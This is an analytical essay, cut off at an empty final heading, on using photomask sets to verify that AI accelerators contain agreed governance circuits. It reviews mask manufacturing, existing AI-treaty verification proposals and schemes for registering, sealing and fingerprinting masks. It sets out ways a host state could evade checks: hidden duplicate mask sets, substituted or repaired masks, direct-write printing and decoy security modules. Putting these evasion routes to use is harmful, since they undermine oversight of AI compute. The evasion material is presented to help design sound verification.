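# Photomask sets as a control and accounting point for verifying chip designs

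## What a mask set is and why it could serve to check chip designs

A photomask, also called a mask or reticle, is a patterned plate that a chip factory uses to print one layer of a circuit. Light shines through the mask, or reflects off it in the newest machines, and projects the pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer. A chip has many stacked layers, so each design needs many masks, which together form its mask set. Every copy of a design comes from the same set or duplicates of it, however many copies the factory makes.

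Suppose states agreed that every AI accelerator, the kind of chip on which companies train and run large AI models, had to carry governance features. These are circuits that let others verify or enforce rules on the chip's location or use. Somebody would have to check that the chips leaving the factories contained those circuits. Looking inside a finished chip usually means destroying it, and factories make chips by the hundred thousand. There are far fewer masks, so an inspector who knew what was on them, and that no others were in use, would know a great deal about every chip.

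### From a circuit description to a wafer

Engineers first describe a chip as text in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language but specifies circuits. Software converts the text into logic gates and then works out where each gate and wire should go. The result is the layout file, which describes every layer as a collection of polygons. The standard layout formats let a designer define a structure once and repeat it, which is convenient for an accelerator with thousands of near-identical arithmetic units. *Advanced mask manufacturing* (Reita, 2006) describes the steps from layout file to finished mask. The machines have improved since then, but the order of the steps is the same.

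A mask shop, the factory that makes masks, cannot use the layout file as it stands. Software first distorts the shapes to offset the blurring of light at this scale. It also derives some layers that no designer drew, such as those that control where the chip factory implants impurities in the silicon. Then it adds alignment marks and barcodes and cuts everything into trapezoids that the writing machine can draw. The output is the mask data. Reita reports that the file for a single layer of a 90-nanometre design, the leading edge of the mid-2000s, could already exceed 40 gigabytes. The trade magazine Electronic Design cites Nvidia as saying that preparing each mask for its H100 accelerator takes up to half a month of computing on ordinary processors.

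Reita considers this preparation, along with the placement of the patterns on the plate, probably the most critical part of the process. An error here can stay hidden until someone runs electrical tests on finished wafers. A deliberate change at this stage would also reach the finished wafers, and whoever made it would make sure the chip still passed those tests.

A mask blank is a square of very pure quartz glass, six inches on a side and a quarter of an inch thick, coated with a light-blocking film and a layer of resist, a material that changes when radiation strikes it. The mask writer draws the pattern in the resist, using an electron beam for fine features. Chemicals then develop the resist, and a plasma etches away the film left uncovered, making the pattern permanent. Because glass absorbs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, the plate for an EUV mask carries a mirror made of at least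 40 paired layers of molybdenum and silicon, with the pattern on top.

The mask shop then measures feature sizes at a few hundred places and searches the entire plate for defects. For a 90-nanometre mask, the search covered about two trillion pixels. One method compares two chips on the same plate that should be identical. Another compares the plate with a database, essentially the file that drove the mask writer. This second method catches the mask writer's errors but cannot detect a change that somebody made to the data beforehand, because the plate and the file still match.

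Technicians repair defects where they can and scrap the remaining defective plates. In Reita's time, even an established process rarely yielded more than four good masks out of five. Last, technicians cover most masks with a pellicle, a thin transparent membrane that keeps dust out of focus.

The finished mask goes to the fab, the factory that processes wafers. The fab keeps it in a clean store until it is used in a scanner, the lithography machine. The scanner shrinks the mask's image, usually to a quarter of its size, and projects it onto a resist-coated wafer one rectangle at a time until the pattern covers the wafer. The fab develops the resist and then etches, deposits or implants material through the openings. The wafer then returns to a scanner for another mask. Processing all the layers takes a few months.

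### Why one chip needs dozens of masks

Each pass through the scanner prints one pattern. Transistors lie at the bottom of a chip, with tiny vertical contacts above them and then many layers of wiring, joined by more vertical connections. Each layer has a different pattern, so it normally needs at least one mask of its own, though for prototypes and short runs a mask shop may put several layers side by side on one plate to save money.

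Small features raise the number of masks further. Suppose a design calls for parallel lines 40 nanometres apart, but the scanner's light cannot separate lines closer than 80. The fab can use double patterning, in which it prints and etches every other line, then uses another mask to print the missing lines in the gaps. Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* puts the limit of double patterning, with the 193-nanometre light that most advanced scanners use, at a spacing of 38 nanometres for plain lines only. More complicated shapes need more exposures.

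EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and does the same work in fewer steps. Aki Fujimura, who heads the mask-software company D2S, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that one EUV exposure replaces two or even three of the older kind, and that a manufacturer without EUV has to consider triple or quadruple patterning at 7 nanometres and below. (Names like "7 nanometres" label a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer correspond to any particular measurement on the chip.) The industry site SemiWiki describes Chinese research from 2023 that considered using six masks for a single layer to reach 5 nanometres without EUV. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor, finds that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has come close to a 5-nanometre equivalent without EUV. A country that export controls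 have cut off from EUV machines therefore makes more masks per chip, so an inspector has more plates to track and anyone who wants a full second set has more to duplicate.

Tom's Hardware's *New chip crunch looming?* reported in 2023 that older processes needed around 30 masks and the most advanced ones often 70 to 80. Nvidia's H100 took 89, and some designs passed 100. Intel (2026) puts the count for a leading-edge chip at more than 100. The count may well keep rising, since chipmakers are developing multiple patterning for EUV too.

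### What a set costs

Mask makers and chip companies seldom publish prices, so the available figures are estimates by people in the industry. Baas's University of California, Davis lecture slides, *Photomasks*, reproduce figures that AMD's technology chief gave in November 2016. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* gives a range for mid-2022. A panel of mask specialists gives a few more figures in Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, from about 2025.

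| Process generation | Cost of a mask set | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Over $1 million at launch, "far less" since | About 2025, Semiconductor Engineering |
| 28 nm | $2 million | 2016, Baas |
| 28 nm | Over $1 million | 2022, SemiAnalysis |
| 14/16 nm | $4 million | 2016, Baas |
| 7 nm | $8–10 million | 2016, Baas |
| 7 nm | Over $10 million | 2022, SemiAnalysis |
| 3 nm | Heading towards $40 million | 2022, SemiAnalysis |
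| Highly complex logic, generation not given | $10–20 million | About 2025, Semiconductor Engineering |

The highest figures do not agree closely. The $40 million figure was a forecast for a generation then just arriving, while the $10–20 million figure was a panellist's illustration. Tens of millions of dollars for a modern accelerator is probably as precise an estimate as one can give.

A mask set is expensive for a start-up, but rough arithmetic suggests that it is not for a state that wants to break an agreement. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has room for about 65 chips of 800 square millimetres, the size of a large accelerator. A run of 10,000 wafers gives 650,000 chips before defects, so a $20 million mask set adds about $31 to the cost of each. Even in a small secret run of 200 wafers, or 13,000 chips, it adds only about $1,500 to the cost of a chip that sells for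 tens of thousands of dollars. The price of masks will keep hobbyists out but will not deter a government, so the case for controlling masks has to rest on something else.

### Whom the verifier can trust

Ordinary chip security starts from an easier position. A company or defence ministry designs a chip and sends the layout file to a foundry, a fab that makes chips from other firms' designs. The customer worries that someone there will insert a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to the circuitry. But it has a layout file it can trust, can test any of the returned chips, and wants to find out whether they were altered.

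Almost none of this carries over to an agreement between states. The verifier, the party that checks compliance, neither designed the chip nor ordered it. The host, the state whose mask shops and fabs are under scrutiny, may control the designer, the mask shop and the fab. In that case, the host supplies the layout file, the mask data, the mask shop's logs and any sample chips, and its government could have all of them falsified consistently with a single instruction. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for methods that work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance". They count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of features built into chips. They also list checking whether a scanned chip layout matches the circuit description behind it as an open research problem.

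Some hosts do have this much control. Huawei designs processors that SMIC manufactures, and both companies are under Beijing's jurisdiction. Intel designs chips, makes masks for them in California and Oregon, and manufactures some of them in Oregon and Arizona. The mask shop and the fab often belong to the same company, and at the leading edge they usually do. Wang (2026), in *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says*, reports that chipmakers outsource conventional masks but keep their most advanced EUV masks in-house. An American firm that has its accelerators made in Taiwan would need accomplices under another government to cheat.

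The aim of the cheating also changes. A Trojan usually adds something to a design, while a host that wants accelerators without governance features has to remove or disable those features. This could take only a small change. The circuitry for a location check might be present as agreed on nearly every mask, while one wiring layer omits the connection the check needs to have any effect.

A verifier also can't demand to see everything. The layout of a leading accelerator is among its designer's most valuable secrets, and the verifier may represent a commercial and military rival. Even an honest host therefore has good reasons to refuse the access a verifier would need to detect cheating.

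### Few plates, many chips

Masks are an attractive place to check designs because a hundred or so plates determine the pattern of several hundred thousand chips, and whatever is on a plate appears on every wafer it prints. Fujimura makes this point about quality control, where a small variation on the mask is repeated throughout production, and it applies equally to a missing circuit. Reita observes that the mask business follows the number of new designs and redesigns, not the volume of chips. The inspectors' workload would scale in much the same way. If a fab doubled its output of an agreed design, they might have little more to check than some extra duplicate masks.

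A mask is also a physical object, a heavy piece of glass that somebody has to make on specialised machines, carry to a scanner, clean and eventually throw away. Each of those steps can leave a trace, whereas a layout file can be copied across a border in a second without the original going missing.

A chip design can need more masks than a single set contains. Designs go through revisions, and each revision needs at least some new masks. SemiAnalysis counts six revisions of one Intel server chip before it shipped, and twelve versions of its successor by mid-2022, when it was still unfinished. Masks also wear out, and EUV masks do so sooner than older types. Ezequiel Russell of the memory maker Micron says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that his company keeps duplicates so that scanners can keep running while other masks are being cleaned or inspected. A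 spare copy is therefore not evidence of cheating, but an undeclared copy, or one whose pattern differed from the original, would be cause for concern.

Masks fix the shapes of a chip's circuitry, but not the software that runs on the chip, the keys that a factory loads into it or the tiny fuses that the factory blows after printing. Any of these might switch a governance feature off, so even a perfect check of the masks would establish only that the agreed circuitry was there to be used.

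### Registering, sealing and inspecting

Registering, sealing and inspecting masks could together make mask sets a way to verify chip designs. Registering means keeping a mask register, open to the verifier, that lists every mask made for the covered chips with its identity, design, location and fate. The register tracks fate because shops scrap many masks, and one that was recorded as rejected but kept might still print working chips. Sealing means closing a container or store so that nobody can remove, swap or alter a mask without leaving evidence. Inspecting means measuring or imaging the pattern on a mask and comparing it with the agreed design, which the parties have examined and accepted as containing the required features.

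The controls depend on one another. An inspection establishes what is on a mask only for the day it takes place. After that, only a seal or continuous observation can show that the mask has not been altered or replaced. Sealing a mask that nobody has inspected does not reveal what is on it. Both controls apply only to masks the verifier knows about, so they depend on a complete register.

Verification is harder because masks cannot stay under seal for long. They are loaded into scanners for use and taken out for cleaning, repair and pellicle replacement. A workable scheme would have to track them through the factory around the clock without slowing production much.

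### Four ways around the register

Even with all three controls running, a verifier has four cases to consider. In the simplest, the host makes a complete second set of masks without the governance features, keeps it off the register, and prints chips from it, perhaps at night on the same scanners or in a fab the verifier has never visited. Inspecting the registered masks would not reveal this, because they remain genuine. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the mask shops' machines, the consumption of blanks and wafers, or the chips themselves.

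A host could also substitute a few masks and print the other layers from the registered ones. Ordinary design revisions already work this way. One or two extra masks are cheaper and quicker to make than a hundred, and they leave less evidence. But they have to go through the scanner in the middle of an otherwise legitimate run, which may give a watchful inspector at the fab a better chance of catching the substitution.

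Someone could alter a registered mask without making another plate. Mask shops have repair tools that can remove stray material with a laser, an ion beam or a microscopic stylus, and can deposit material where some is missing. A technician could use the same tools to cut or bridge a connection after the inspectors had left. Repairs are routine, so a log entry for one would not arouse suspicion.

The remaining possibility is to print without conventional masks. An electron beam can write a pattern directly onto a wafer, and a stamp can press one into the resist. Direct writing is far too slow to mass-produce whole accelerators, but a cheat might need it for only one layer and could print the rest with registered masks. Reita discussed direct writing for selected critical layers in 2006 as a way to save money. The definition of a conventional mask is also due to change. According to TrendForce's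 *ASML Expands High-NA EUV Push with TSMC, Samsung and Intel* (2026), the largest chipmakers plan a pilot line for 12-inch masks by 2031 and production with them by 2033. An agreement that defined a mask as a six-inch quartz plate would no longer cover some of the most advanced chips within a few years.

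## What proposals for AI agreements say about checking designs at the fab

Researchers have been publishing detailed plans for verifying AI agreements since 2023, but these plans hardly mention masks. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the policies in eight such plans by purpose. Eleven kinds of policy deal with newly made chips, including production caps, export controls, chip registries and fab inspections, but none concerns masks. Several plans do require new chips to include particular circuits, and some describe how inspectors could check for them.

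### Counting chips

Shavit (2023) proposed one of the earliest detailed schemes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* A chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would occasionally save a record of the AI model held in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later read the records from a random sample of chips and compare them with the developer's account of its training runs. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

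The scheme needs hardware that accepts only approved firmware, which Shavit assumes the chips have. An inspector checks a chip's serial number, reads its records and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit reasons that most attacks on hardware leave damage that is almost impossible to hide. The inspection works against an owner who breaks into a compliant chip, but a chip printed from altered masks would show no damage because it was never compliant. Shavit raises the possibility that the chipmaker and the owner collude, but is concerned about a back door in the firmware, not a change to the circuitry.

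The inspectors' workload also grows with the number of chips. Shavit estimates that with ten million chips in the world, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. If each inspector examines 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors. Checking a mask surely takes longer than reading a chip's records, but the number of masks hardly grows as more chips are made.

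*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a hypothetical arrangement, which it expressly does not recommend as policy. Cutting-edge fabs would report their stocks of AI chips and chip-making machines, and inspectors would monitor the gates and search for undeclared machines. The arrangement also includes "design information verification". In nuclear safeguards, that phrase means checking that a plant has the layout its operator declared, so in a fab it probably refers to the building and its equipment, not the chips.

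Baker proposes that inspectors examine some chips shortly after production. Baker also considers inspecting the chip-making machines to make sure that they put the required devices into chips, but thinks this might be much harder and could disrupt production and expose more secrets. Inspecting masks would disrupt production less, since a fab could keep working with a duplicate while inspectors examined the original. It would not protect secrets any better, because a full mask set reveals at least as much about a design as a finished chip does.

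Treaty drafts focus more on where chips go than on what is in them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher and colleagues, would let countries keep using AI chips under supervision. The methods of supervision it lists include on-chip mechanisms that would let the treaty's Executive Council disable a chip remotely. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the draft would also halt production at any fab whose output nobody can track. By their classification, none of the four proposals that set out fairly complete agreements, including this draft, provides for inspections inside fabs. The three proposals that do include such inspections are all studies of verification methods.

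Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could keep new chips under control today. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only ASML makes EUV machines. They argue that nobody could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips, and that governments could stop production as a last resort. This is a strong argument against a hidden fab, but a known fab could still use a hidden mask set. An inspector who only counted chips leaving the fab would not notice that an accelerator lacked its governance feature. Koopmanschap and Barten also set aside how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which includes the problem of detecting a mask set made on a government's orders.

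### Sending inspectors into the fab

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes how inspectors could verify an agreement to build only chips with certain governance mechanisms. They could check for those mechanisms in a sample of chips at the fab, "potentially midway through production".

An inspector who stops a wafer midway through production can use an electron microscope to examine the layer the fab has just printed, because that layer is still on top. In a finished chip, dozens of other layers may cover it. The layer's pattern comes directly from its mask, so this inspection checks the mask indirectly, though only one mask at a time. A host that knew when the inspectors were coming could also print from the agreed mask that day and from another the next.

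*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates two tasks. Inspectors could visit fabs to verify that they make only authorised designs, and someone would also have to verify that new chips have governance mechanisms that meet their specification. Masks suit the first task well because they can be compared with authorised designs. The second task requires experts to understand the circuit. They would have to check each design, and check it again after any revision that affected the mechanism, before comparing masks with it would be useful.

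*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab has the capacity it claims, puts the agreed measures into its chips and makes nothing without authorisation. The task is manageable because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips.

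Under a separate measure, international inspectors would examine the chip's design for back doors, then test a few randomly chosen chips to confirm that the fab had made what they approved. Scher and Thiergart think this might take many rounds of tests while the chip is still in development. They suggest assigning the work to a small group of experts from each country, working under strict security, because the group would learn a rival's design secrets.

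Scher and Thiergart also propose tracking the materials and parts that go into chip production, from raw materials to EUV machines, but they doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. They do not list masks, which would belong in this category. The same doubt would not apply to masks, because a finished mask normally serves one design, while a blank wafer can become almost any chip. Their study assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on evasion, far more than a second mask set costs.

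In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes enlisting chip companies to help stop research that leads to better AI chips. The same measures would also help to check designs. TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung see a good deal of the designs they manufacture, and independent laboratories could take finished chips apart to confirm what the companies report. Scher would also involve the makers of chip-design software and have foundries limit access to their process design kits, the files a designer needs to lay out a chip for a particular fab.

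Anyone preparing an undeclared mask set might well need both the software and a kit, so these controls could expose a rogue company. They would be less effective against a government that can order its own foundry to help. Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms does not include masks.

### Matching a chip to its claimed design

Baker and colleagues give the most detail on how to check a chip when both its designer and its manufacturer are under suspicion. Inspectors have to show that the chip's physical layout is the one the host declared, and that this layout produces the declared circuit with nothing added.

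To check the layout, inspectors would take a random sample of chips and remove their layers one at a time, imaging each with an electron microscope. Chip companies already do this to investigate failures and in intellectual property disputes. To check the circuit, inspectors could work backwards from the layout to a list of gates and connections, or they could rerun the design software on the declared circuit description and see whether it produces the same layout. However, the software may give different results from one run to the next, and a single modern design can occupy between 20,000 and 100,000 processor cores at once.

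Delayering a sample of chips with up to 100 layers each could be too slow to catch a violation in time. Baker and colleagues suggest using more chips and more machines. Given a hundred copies of a hundred-layer chip, a laboratory could grind each copy down to a different layer and image all the layers at the same time. It could also divide each layer among many electron beams. Baker and colleagues cite mask writers, some of which have 260,000 beams, as an example of what imaging equipment might achieve. This is the only mention of masks in this analysis, and they do not propose inspecting the masks themselves.

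Another suggestion for saving time is to scan only certain components, such as a security module. But Baker and colleagues warn elsewhere in the same analysis that a security module might be a decoy, present but not functionally connected to the rest of the chip. A scan of the module alone would not detect this. Inspectors would also have to trace the module's connections into the surrounding circuitry, where a host that wanted to disable a feature by changing a single wiring layer might well make the change.

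Baker and colleagues also list "oversight of manufacturing" as an alternative or supplement to taking chips apart. They mark it, like delayering and circuit verification, as challenging or ambitious if states want strong and timely assurance. Controlling the masks would be one way to oversee manufacturing. Inspectors could compare the declared layout with the masks instead of with sampled chips, and a match would hold for every chip printed from those masks. They would still have to determine whether the layout produced the declared circuit.

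### Locking machines to one design

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains the most complete scheme for supervising production. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a proposed device that houses an AI chip and a guarantee processor in a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor reports on or restricts what the chip does. Under the scheme, an international body would settle on a standard design and then make sure factories built it correctly.

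In the fab that makes guarantee processors, the body could have each machine locked to the standard design. A machine could make anything else only with authorisation from the body's representative. Security cameras would cover every facility involved in production, and each major bloc of countries might keep one person on site at all times. The facilities would restrict access and check their staff for links to intelligence agencies.

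Someone other than the manufacturer would then run automated tests on every guarantee processor. Each production line would send its chips to randomly chosen testing sites in tamper-evident packaging, so that a cheat could not steer altered chips to a friendly laboratory. Testers would examine about one in a thousand finished devices much more closely, by feeding them unexpected inputs, tampering with them to see whether they disabled themselves, and imaging the chips in detail to compare them with the design. Devices would also go to customers at random, and independent researchers could obtain some to attack. The body would invite teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to corrupt the whole process, and reward those that succeeded.

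Aarne and Petrie calculate that if someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, there would be a 63% chance of at least one being in the sample. Because imaging is expensive, they allow testers to image only part of the sample. If testers imaged one sampled device in ten, the chance of catching an alteration that only imaging could reveal would fall below 10%.

The lock on the machines comes closest to controlling masks, although Aarne and Petrie raise it only as a possibility and refer to "manufacturing equipment" in general. Most machines in a fab work the same way whatever the design. The pattern comes from the mask in the scanner, so a lock would have to make the scanner reject any mask not on an approved list. Someone would have to work out how the scanner identifies approved masks and who can change the list.

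A lock also works better for guarantee processors than for accelerators. Aarne and Petrie have in mind a facility that makes one standard chip. But an accelerator foundry may use the same scanners for many customers, each with its own masks and revisions, so a representative there would constantly have to authorise new masks.

Aarne and Petrie also propose a registry of flexHEG devices, other AI chips, data centres, fabs and chip-making equipment. Inspectors would visit fabs at random to check whether any line was producing unregistered AI chips and whether each registered machine remained on its registered line. The registry has no separate entry for masks or mask shops. A host with an undeclared mask set could leave every registered machine in place and load the extra masks between visits. If it then kept the resulting chips away from the testing sites, the one-in-a-thousand sample would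 never include them.

States that distrust each other's factories could rely less on inspecting them. Two blocs could each design and manufacture a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would shut down if the processors' outputs differed. A bloc that altered its own masks would gain little unless the other did the same. This would cost more, but Aarne and Petrie think an increase from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip would be tolerable. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure around the two processors.

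### How feasible the authors think it is

The proposals give very different impressions of how hard all this would be.

| Proposal | What the authors assess | Their judgement | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs | High feasibility, in under a year | Not listed among the measures for chip production |
| Scher and Thiergart | Tracking raw materials and components | Medium feasibility, in one to three years | Would fit here, but not listed |
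| Baker and colleagues | Delayering sampled chips, verifying circuits, overseeing manufacturing | Challenging or ambitious | Mask writers mentioned once, for their number of beams |
| Aarne and Petrie | Getting altered devices past the full set of checks | "Extremely difficult" for an attacker | Implied by the lock on machines, no entry in the registry |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Keeping new chips inside a control regime | Technically achievable today | No category |

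These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. Scher and Thiergart assume that the political will exists, and once governments have agreed to let inspectors into a fab, sending them is mostly a matter of organisation. Telling an agreed chip from a slightly altered one is a research problem, and Baker and colleagues treat it as one. A verifier could therefore have inspectors in every leading fab within a year and still be unable to tell whether the chips matched the agreed design.

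Fab inspections could also miss the mask shop, which may be on another site or even in another country. An inspector at Intel's Arizona site, for instance, might see masks arrive from out of state without knowing how many others the shop had made.

Someone also has to hold the design that inspectors compare chips with. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral third-party authorities for this kind of work, and ways of sharing data that protect companies' secrets. With a neutral authority, the host would not have to hand its designs directly to a rival. But an authority that kept several countries' most valuable chip designs in one place would be a prime target for spies.

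Ilhan and colleagues evaluated existing defences against tampering, from design to manufacturing, and found that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend combining several, with stricter checks for chips where a successful attack would do more harm. AI accelerators covered by a treaty would presumably need the strictest checks. Mask inspection could then be one of several checks and would not have to catch every form of cheating alone.

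How much masks matter depends on whether an agreement puts its governance features in separate processors or in the AI chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could develop a separate secure processor and enclosure in one to two years, and that mass-producing them and fitting them to existing chips would take about another year. They estimate that building equivalent security into the AI chips would take longer, perhaps three to five years. With separate processors, the verifier could concentrate on the masks for one fairly simple chip, whose design might even be public. If the features were inside the AI chips, the verifier would have to check a hundred or so commercially sensitive masks for every new model. Checking new masks also would not cover the AI chips that already exist, which number roughly 20 million by the count Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

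## How masks could be registered, sealed and released for use

No published proposal explains how a verifier could track a mask from writing to destruction. However, fabs already track their own masks closely, and patents and research on chip security describe several of the other parts needed. Combining these into one scheme takes engineering analysis. Some of the steps come from sources written for other purposes, and the rest are inferences about what a verifier would need.

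### Committing to the design

Before the mask shop wrote any masks, the host would commit to the agreed design with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Moving a single polygon in the file changes the hash completely, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. The host could therefore give the verifier the hash and keep the layout secret. If the host later presented a different layout as the agreed one, the hashes would not match.

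Hashing each layer separately would let the host reveal one layer later without revealing the others. The host should also add a long random number to each file before hashing it. Otherwise a verifier who guessed what was on a simple layer could confirm the guess by hashing it.

The mask data need commitments too, because the correction software alters the shapes after the parties have agreed on the layout. To confirm that the mask data came from that layout, the parties could rerun the same version of the software on a computer both had inspected. Because this takes so much computing, they would probably rerun it only on randomly chosen regions. If the software's output varied between runs, they would have to compare the shapes instead of the hashes.

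In *Fab Forensics*, Bloom, Narahari and Simha (2010) propose recording the conversion of a chip's layout as it happens. They would fit every workstation that edits or converts the layout with a trusted platform module, a small security chip. The module hashes the approved editing software, then adds each change to the hash along with who made it, where and when. It signs the result and sends it to the company that designed the layout, which can repeat the calculation. Each hash incorporates the one before, so removing an earlier step would change every later hash. Finally, the mask writer adds a serial number for the production run.

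The mask would also print the final hash onto every chip, either as a tiny picture or in a register that a tester can read through one of the chip's pins. Storing the full details of three log entries would take about 936 transistors per mask, a negligible number on a modern accelerator.

Bloom and colleagues want to catch rogue employees. They assume that the fab's owner is honest and that no employee can open the computers and tamper with the hardware. Neither assumption holds when the host controls the fab. They also acknowledge that anyone who compromised the security chips could easily forge the record. Under an agreement between states, the verifier would have to help choose and install those chips and then monitor the machines that contained them.

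### Writing the mask in front of a witness

At the mask shop, an inspector would check that the hash of the file entering the mask writer matched the committed hash. The inspector would then watch the plate, in person or by camera, through development, etching, inspection, repair and pellicle fitting, because an unobserved hour at any of these stages might be long enough for someone to swap it.

The mask writer's software could still accept the right file and draw something else, so someone would also have to compare the finished pattern with the committed data. Watching the process is useful because it lets the verifier count the plates the shop makes from the file during the session and track what happens to each.

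Each plate also needs a serial number. Mask shops already write a barcode into the same film as the circuit, and the scanner reads it to identify the mask. According to an ASML manual for its older scanners, the user chooses the code, which can be up to 12 characters long, or 24 as an option. Anyone with a mask writer can therefore put the same code on another plate.

The barcode also complicates the commitment. Two duplicates with different serial numbers have slightly different mask data, so hashes of their whole files would differ even though the circuits are identical. The host would have to commit to the circuit and the label separately.

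### Telling one mask from another

Since a barcode is easy to copy, the verifier needs a physical fingerprint, a property of the plate that a cheat cannot reproduce. Karve, Muthinti and colleagues describe one method in a US patent, *Secure fingerprinting of a trusted photomask* (2024). The mask maker deliberately adds rows of tiny bumps to the edges of some lines, typically 1 to 50 nanometres high and 1 to 1,000 nanometres apart. Under a microscope, the bumps look like ordinary roughness. Their height and spacing can vary from place to place, and bumps on facing edges can line up or alternate.

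The bumps print onto the wafer along with the circuit, and the customer reads them from the wafer rather than the mask. A scanning system directs an electromagnetic signal at the places where the bumps should be and analyses the reflection. Karve and colleagues suggest deriving three numbers from the reflection: its strength and two measures of how the roughness varies along an edge. In one version, the system adds the three numbers to get a signature. To learn what the signature should be, the customer first prints a wafer from the genuine mask under controlled conditions.

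A customer representative could do the check at the fab when the first wafer is finished, before approving the rest of the order. Random checks on later wafers would guard against someone switching masks partway through. A mismatch means that the expected bumps are missing or different. The fab may have used the wrong mask by mistake, or someone may have replaced, altered or damaged the right one. The test can't tell which happened, so the fab has to find the mask and examine it.

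A match is weaker evidence. Karve and colleagues recommend putting bumps in every component of the circuit, reasoning that a forger who redraws a component will lose its bumps. But a technician who cuts one connection with a repair tool may not touch any bumps, which would leave the signature unchanged. The patent also gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often normal variation in the fab would cause a false alarm.

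The method depends on the customer trusting the mask maker. It assumes that a forger cannot find all the bumps among the billions of features on a mask. A host that owns the mask shop does not have to search, because the bumps are in the data that drives its mask writer. Karve and colleagues suggest keeping the bumps in a separate file, but the shop must still load that file, and its inspection machines would report the bumps as defects unless they were also given the file. If the shop writes two plates from the same files, both carry the same bumps, so the fingerprint identifies the pattern but not the individual plate.

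The verifier could supply a new file of bumps for each plate on the day the plate is written. This would distinguish duplicates, but the host would want to examine the file first to check that the bumps wouldn't damage its chips.

Accidental differences between plates would suit a verifier better, since nobody chooses them. No mask writer puts every edge exactly where the data specify. *Secure photomask with blocking aperture*, a 2010 US patent, suggests recognising a mask by the "thumbprint" of light that it scatters. *Mask Fingerprint Using Mask Sensitive Circuit* (Leobandung and Wu, 2022) instead describes a circuit on the chip whose behaviour depends on the mask that printed it.

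Suppose the verifier measures 300 edges on a plate and records whether each edge's error is further out or further in than the plate's average. Two unrelated plates would agree at about 150 edges. If the errors were independent, the chance of their agreeing at 240 or more would be below one in 10²⁴, so the verifier could accept a plate as genuine even if a fifth of its measurements had changed. Real errors are not fully independent, because plates from the same machine have some errors in common, and the verifier would have to subtract those first.

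That tolerance matters because masks change with use. *A reticle quality management strategy in wafer fabs* (Bhattacharyya, Son and colleagues, 2004) describes crystals, or haze, that grow on masks during production even if the masks arrive clean. Fabs clean the haze off, but KLA-Tencor warns in *Reticle Manufacturing*, a description of its inspection machines, that repeated cleaning or exposure can degrade the pattern. Comparing each edge with the average would cancel the change if cleaning moved all the edges by the same amount, but it would not cancel uneven wear, so the verifier should measure the fingerprint before and after each cleaning and update the register. Fabs already inspect masks after cleaning them, and the extra measurement could take place then.

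The host can protect its secrets by allowing measurements only on the border of the plate, which has alignment marks but no circuitry. These measurements would be enough to identify the plate, but detecting any alteration to the circuit in the middle would require a check of the pattern.

### Sealing an object that people handle every day

A mask travels in a pod, a small closed box. Entegris' manual *200 mm Reticle SMIF Pod* describes a common type that holds six-inch plates and protects them from static and ultraviolet light. Its door has valves through which a fab can flush the pod with inert gas. An inspector could put a tamper-evident seal across the door without covering the valves. Between the mask shop and the fab, the seal would work much as it does on any other valuable cargo. On arrival, an inspector at the fab would check the seal, read the barcode and compare the fingerprint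 with the register.

Sealing individual pods inside the fab soon becomes impractical. If scanners loaded each of 160 masks once a day, inspectors would have to remove and replace 160 seals daily for one chip design. Silicon Saxony's *Reticle logistics automation*, a statement by a supplier of fab robots, mentions thousands of masks in circulation. Fabs use automated handling partly because people contaminate masks, so they would not welcome a scheme that required inspectors to open pods by hand.

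The verifier could instead treat the whole lithography area as the sealed container. Masks would move freely among the stores and scanners inside it, but someone would identify each mask at a checkpoint as it entered or left. Spares, retired masks and masks on their way to another site would still have individual seals. For masks in regular use, the pod could carry an electronic seal that recorded the time of each opening, a type nuclear inspectors already use.

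The checkpoint would have to catch masks that people carried as well as those in pods, since a plate fits in a briefcase.

Cleaning and repair create the largest gap in this system. Kyaw, Taylor and Fakhoury (2023), in *Duplicate Reticles Management System*, list damage and off-site cleaning or repair among the reasons GlobalFoundries keeps duplicates at its fab in Malta, New York. A mask sent off-site leaves the sealed area, spends time outside its pod and comes back slightly changed by legitimate work. The pod would need to be sealed for both trips, and a witness or camera would have to monitor the work. Fingerprints taken before and after would show that the same plate had returned, but a repaired mask would also need a new pattern check.

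### How fabs already identify and track masks

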